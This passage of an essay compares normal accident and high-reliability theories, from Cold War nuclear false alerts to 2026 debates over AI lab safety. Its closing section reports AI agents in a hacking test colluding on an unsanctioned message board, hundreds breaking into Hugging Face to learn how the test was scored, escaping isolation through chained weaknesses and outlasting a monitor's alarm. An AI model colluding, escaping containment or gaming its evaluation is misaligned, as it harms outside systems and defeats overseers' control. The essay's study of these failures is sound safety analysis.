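On 9 November 1979 warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Someone had fed test data into the computers that handled live warnings, much the same mistake as with the Tampa tape seventeen years earlier. This time the military made a lasting change. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes a separate $16 million test site that allowed NORAD to stop testing on the live system.

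The next false warning, on 3 June 1980, had a different cause. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reconstructed the events in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At about 2:26 a.m., a display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon a screen at the Pentagon's command post showed a different attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

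NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own staff could not see that it was reporting a false attack. On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC crews started their engines again.

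Sagan's theory fits the origin of this incident, because a routine safety check generated the false alarm. High-reliability theory fits the recovery better, because redundancy worked. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar as well as through NORAD. The direct feeds did not pass through the faulty circuit, so they showed nothing. Staff also noticed that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Within minutes, every post had decided that the alarm was false.

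Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", since people had caught the machine's error. They reported that from January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four incidents reached the next level, which brings in more senior officers, and none reached the last, which brings in the president. But the senators noticed confusion after the staff had rejected the data, and they wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack if it had followed a burst of false signals. GAO was more worried and wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert, though he trusted human safeguards to prevent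 a crisis.

The repairs after June were sensible. NORAD changed the format of the test messages, added software to check outgoing warnings and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC had previously told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. In the earlier arithmetic, SAC moved from letting any one source raise the alert towards requiring two to agree.

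Other problems took longer to fix. GAO had already called for a reliable power supply for the warning computers, but NORAD still lacked one in 1981. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, gave November of that year as the date for the power supply and reported that false events were still occurring. Even so, the military learned more from the failures of 1979 and 1980 than from the events of 1962. One likely reason is that the later failures were public, and senators and auditors pressed for answers. SAC's secret operations in 1962 had largely escaped the outside scrutiny that the Berkeley group's organizations worked under.

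### Sagan's verdict and the 1994 symposium

Sagan concluded that the evidence supported normal accident theory more strongly. Safety had competed with readiness and with the interests of particular commands, backups had created new dangers, and officers had hidden mistakes. He did not think the organizations were incompetent. Political leaders had asked them always to be able to launch a devastating attack at a moment's notice, and never to have a serious accident or an unauthorized launch. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never dilemma". Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan as writing that the military had less success than the public knew, but "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

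That last phrase is a significant concession, because Perrow's theory leads one to expect serious accidents and the worst ones did not happen. Sagan's case rests on how the organizations behaved rather than on outcomes. He also looked for close calls, much as the Berkeley group had looked for success, and close calls alone cannot show how many operations went safely. His more modest conclusion is easier to defend. Borrie quotes him as saying that anyone who thinks the weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it, and not appeal to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

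In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a symposium on the book. In his contribution, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had described how some unusual organizations worked and had never claimed that good management could prevent accidents indefinitely. He thought the two bodies of research complemented each other.

La Porte was partly right, particularly about learning. Sagan assembled the optimistic theory from several writers, including Wildavsky, and included the prediction that organizations can learn from trial and error, a method the Berkeley group had rejected. But *High reliability organizations* quotes Sagan as attributing to the optimists the "much more plausible belief" that good organizations can compensate for human weaknesses, rather than a belief in perfect people. Many admirers of the Berkeley research do believe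 something close to this, even if the researchers were more careful.

Perrow used the symposium to stress power and interests, and wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". La Porte and Rochlin replied to Perrow separately, again rejecting the position he had assigned to them and defending the study of organizations that succeed. Sagan answered in "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability" that the theories do make different predictions and that both need to take conflicts inside organizations more seriously. Hopkins's objection that interests replace Perrow's theory instead of extending it applies here too.

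Mascini's *Risky Information* (1998) later examined such conflicts directly, using 208 reports of accidents and near misses written by employees at a large factory between 1990 and 1995. Employees judged close colleagues more gently than people in other departments. They were also harsher when an event had left no damage, apparently because the person they blamed was less likely to face consequences. Together with rank, these factors explained just over 40 percent of the variation in how harshly people judged one another. Mascini counts this as support for normal accident theory. The study is good evidence that reports of near misses reflect office politics as well as facts, but a study of one factory cannot rule out that a better culture would reduce the bias.

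### Good defenses or good luck

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who led the critique of both camps, makes the best case for good defenses. Her paper *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) credits simple mechanical safeguards and very conservative design. Weapon designers relied on three principles. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb. Incompatibility means those parts respond only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Inoperability means that in a fire, for example, a vital part fails before the isolation does, leaving the bomb inoperable. These protections do not depend on anyone understanding the accident while it happens, so they avoid the difficulty at the center of Perrow's theory.

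Some of the accidents severely tested the weapons' safeguards. In September 1980 a repairman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that pierced a Titan II missile. The fuel later exploded and threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. The designers can fairly say that they included several safeguards so that one could hold if others failed.

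Better safeguards came too late to explain why earlier weapons survived hazards that nobody had designed them to withstand. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories did much of the work on protecting weapons from fires and crashes between 1968 and 1972, and some older weapons that fell short of the 1968 standards stayed on alert until 1990. Borrie notes that designers did not understand some of the dangers until at least the 1960s. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two four-megaton bombs. Borrie, drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser, reports that one began its detonation sequence and that a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safeguard had failed.

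The number of harmless accidents doesn't settle the question either. Blair (2014), in a review of Schlosser's book, describes a document that lists at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents from 1950 to 1968, including 32 serious accidents. If each serious accident had carried a 1 in 20 chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been 0.95³², or about one in five. The absence of an explosion is therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted, but also with a risk close to zero, so the count alone isn't enough to tell whether skill or luck prevented one.

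The details of each near miss are more informative, especially how many independent safeguards were left when it ended. By that measure, luck probably mattered a lot in the 1950s and 1960s, and engineering mattered more later. Sandia's engineers had to overcome Air Force resistance to installing their devices. At Goldsboro, one more failure could have caused a nuclear explosion. In June 1980, the staff still had the satellites, the radars and two further levels of consultation before anyone would have asked the president for a decision.

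## What arguments about AI labs take from each side

Both theories entered the debate about artificial intelligence in 2018. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organization. He drew on the five habits that Weick and his coauthors described, and concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot reach that standard. The same year, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, used Perrow's theory to warn of "normal AI accidents". He argued that even narrow AI applications are often opaque and tightly coupled to other systems, so an error can spread before anyone detects it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used both theories in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They accepted that accidents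 in complex systems are hard to avoid, but urged AI developers to become high-reliability organizations.

The arguments of 2026 concern particular companies and real incidents, and some of the people making them start from neither theory.

### Drift without rule-breaking

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most developed pessimistic case, arguing that AI labs can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. The concept in their title comes from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. People normalize deviance when they repeatedly break a safety norm without causing a disaster, and so come to see the practice as acceptable.

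Before the Challenger accident, engineers had recorded erosion in the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe flight made the erosion look less worrying. On the night of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer argued against launching the next morning. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts. In Vaughan's account, the managers were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

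Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift and find all of them in AI labs. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof, so people who want to delay a release have to show that it is dangerous. Past success gives false assurance, because each model a company releases without a catastrophe becomes an argument for releasing a more capable one. Structural secrecy arises when the division of labor keeps warnings from the people who make decisions, even if nobody is hiding anything. Sagan's officers, by contrast, hid evidence deliberately. Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which was supposed to check Boeing's work. AI companies likewise write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

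A lab could follow all its rules while this happens. Staff would still run the tests and reviewers would still sign off, but the results they were willing to accept would gradually change.

The paper cites Perrow and Sagan but none of the high-reliability researchers. But its argument takes little from Perrow, because commercial pressure can cause drift even in a simple, loosely coupled system. Barkett and colleagues blame Three Mile Island partly on informal workarounds that operators had come to accept. They present this explanation as complementary to Perrow's, but it is closer to Hopkins's, because it implies that better habits could have prevented the accident.

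The paper's proposed remedies are consistent with the Berkeley research. Safety staff would report outside the chain of command that ships products, and they could halt releases without being overridden by product managers, a power that resembles a sailor's authority on a carrier deck. Managers would have to answer objections in writing. Each new generation of models would need its own evidence of safety before the company extended its release. Outside evaluators would have access and funding that did not depend on the developers, and staff could report incidents anonymously and without blame, as people in aviation do. Labs would also investigate every odd behavior in a model, a practice that high-reliability researchers call "preoccupation with failure."

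The Berkeley group studied organizations with good safety records, whereas Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters, so their evidence is biased in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift can end badly but not how often it does. They also concede that the departures of safety researchers and the changes to safety policies are as consistent with learning as with drift. People in AI are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were. An engineer can inspect an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning at all.

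One proposed test would compare successive versions of the labs' safety policies, so researchers would not have to wait for a disaster. If labs are learning, changes should follow new safety information and make the thresholds stricter or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive. The idea is useful, but the results could be hard to interpret. A lab might sensibly relax a rule that had proved useless, and a competitor's release and a new safety finding could easily come in the same month.

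### Nuclear power as a model

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework for severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. OpenAI releases systems and improves the safeguards when problems emerge, which it calls "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the time for trial and error is over".

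Robinson's argument draws on what he saw at OpenAI and parallels the Berkeley group's idea of "trials without errors". He blames a method that the company could change, whereas Perrow blamed the technology, though Robinson's remark about guaranteed failures may sound like Perrow.

He proposes running AI labs more like nuclear plants or airlines. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he wants careful planning and layers of redundant safeguards to keep "occasional and inevitable human error" from leading to disaster. Nuclear plants were Perrow's main example of a technology that such layers could not make safe, and Sagan showed how backups can fail together. A lab could gain little from having filters, automated monitors and human reviewers if one weakness defeated them all. That might happen if the monitoring model had the same blind spots as the model it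 monitored.

Robinson wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*). The company could hire such people, but they would probably help more with procedures than with understanding how a model will behave.

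In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from nuclear power, that competitors can regulate themselves. He argues from the companies' shared interests rather than from either theory. He writes that AI firms are "hostages of one another" because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow.

American nuclear companies faced a similar problem after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates its members' plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the institute. It is an encouraging example for high-reliability theory, but the companies acted only after a serious accident, and they had advantages that AI labs lack. Most had regional monopolies,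 so they could share safety information without helping a competitor, and a federal regulator could shut their plants if self-regulation failed.

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that some AI accidents are unavoidable and that the industry should learn from them, as aviation did. He shares Perrow's view that some accidents are unavoidable but rejects his conclusion that certain technologies should be given up. He also shares the Berkeley group's emphasis on learning, but the group wanted organizations to learn without having serious accidents. His position is closest to Wildavsky's defense of trial and error.

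Aviation could learn from crashes because each did limited damage and usually left wreckage that independent investigators could examine. Even so, the lesson sometimes came too late to prevent another crash. Faulty sensor data caused software on a Lion Air 737 MAX to push the plane's nose down until it crashed in October 2018, and the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane less than five months later. Barkett and colleagues fear that a large AI accident could be impossible to recover from, or too obscure to teach anyone much. Altman's approach makes sense for small accidents, but it doesn't guarantee that larger ones won't happen.

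### Do AI labs meet the conditions for high reliability?

One of the special conditions that the Berkeley researchers described was near-complete technical knowledge, which AI developers don't have. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI thinks labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It says "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. This emergent complexity is close to what Perrow called interactive complexity.

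*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which cites both Perrow and Leveson, rejects the idea that AI is too new for established safety methods. The paper is probably right about organizations, since constant rushing and a reluctance to pass on bad news do similar damage in any industry. It also points out that a high score on a safety benchmark describes a model, not the people and software around it. But the methods it recommends require engineers to identify a system's dangerous states in advance, which is harder when each new model may behave unexpectedly.

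Technical processes in the Berkeley organizations were also stable, and carrier crews had procedures based on decades of earlier mistakes. By contrast, Robinson oversaw 12 launches in at most three and a half years, an average of at least one every three and a half months, and a lab's experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

It is harder to judge whether leaders and staff agree that safety matters as much as performance. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to pace "the rate of capabilities advancement". In November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI act as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay.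 The Navy, by contrast, had shortened one carrier crew's training to save money. However, Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The decision shows that one company will sacrifice some speed for safety, but the delay probably gained little extra time.

OpenAI also told Reuters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin reports that OpenAI had just shelved a launch because the model failed the company's own safety tests. The decision is better evidence than the statement because it meant giving up a product launch.

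High reliability also depends on people feeling able to report bad news, as sailors could on the carriers. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

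These accounts do not show who is right. A company can enforce confidentiality and still welcome criticism. But other employees will act on what they believe happened, so even a justified dismissal could discourage them from raising concerns if they don't understand which rule their colleague broke.

Of the conditions for high reliability, the leading labs most easily meet the need for money. But the organizations the Berkeley researchers studied spent their money on constant training and spare capacity, which includes spare time. In 华尔街见闻's retelling of his essay, Robinson complains that people at OpenAI were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes.

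Journalists, former employees and evaluators such as METR follow the AI labs closely, but outside scrutiny is still weak in some ways. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked for required testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for common protocols for reporting incidents. But after a White House meeting that autumn, leading AI executives committed to self-regulation instead of government rules, according to Japan Today. They promised to bring in outside analysts, but outsiders may then see only what a company agrees to show them.

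David Manheim, who studies AI risk, gives further reasons for doubt in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023). People in AI disagree about which risks matter most, the field lacks standard safety practices, and any culture is hard to change. In the arguments of 2026, for example, Robinson fears that AI could escape human control, while Kroll and colleagues think that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers in real systems. This disagreement makes AI different from a carrier's flight deck, where everyone knows what accident they are trying to prevent.

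### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Tidy (2026), in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over*, describes tens of thousands of messages from agents that called themselves a "collective".

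Parts of this look like an unforeseen interaction. OpenAI ran the test to measure a danger, and the test produced one. Similarly, the bomber over Thule was there to rule out false alarms but could have caused one. The agents' hacking skills, their interest in the scoring and their means of communication might each have been manageable alone. There may also have been a common-cause failure. If the agents ran on the same model or similar ones, they probably had the same tendencies, which would help explain why more than half joined in.

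Other parts look like neglected precautions. Escape is the most obvious hazard when a company tests systems that can break into computers. Barkett and colleagues, citing OpenAI's August report, write that the agents escaped by exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. Robinson blamed such mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

OpenAI strengthened its security after the break-in, but 华尔街见闻, summarizing Robinson's essay, reports that the safeguards soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. The second incident reflects worse on OpenAI than the first because, after July, this kind of failure was foreseeable.

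The episode therefore fits Kroll and colleagues' argument that people often knew about the hazards behind supposedly freak accidents and failed to act. California took a similar position when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Perrow counts an accident as normal only if everyone tried hard to be safe. The agents' coordination may have surprised everyone, but the weak containment makes it doubtful that the break-in as a whole meets that condition.

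The agents' own behavior is a problem for both theories. In Perrow's accidents, small failures coincide by chance, so dangerous combinations are rare, but the agents looked for weaknesses and could tell one another what they found. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent, and the rest could then follow. The five habits of high-reliability organizations help people notice weaknesses early, but the staff would have to find them before hundreds of agents did.

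OpenAI has since made failures easier to contain. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training runs no longer have live internet access, which loosens the coupling between an experiment and the outside world. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The faster stop may help less than it seems to, because much of the earlier two-and-a-half-hour delay may have passed before anyone decided to stop the run.
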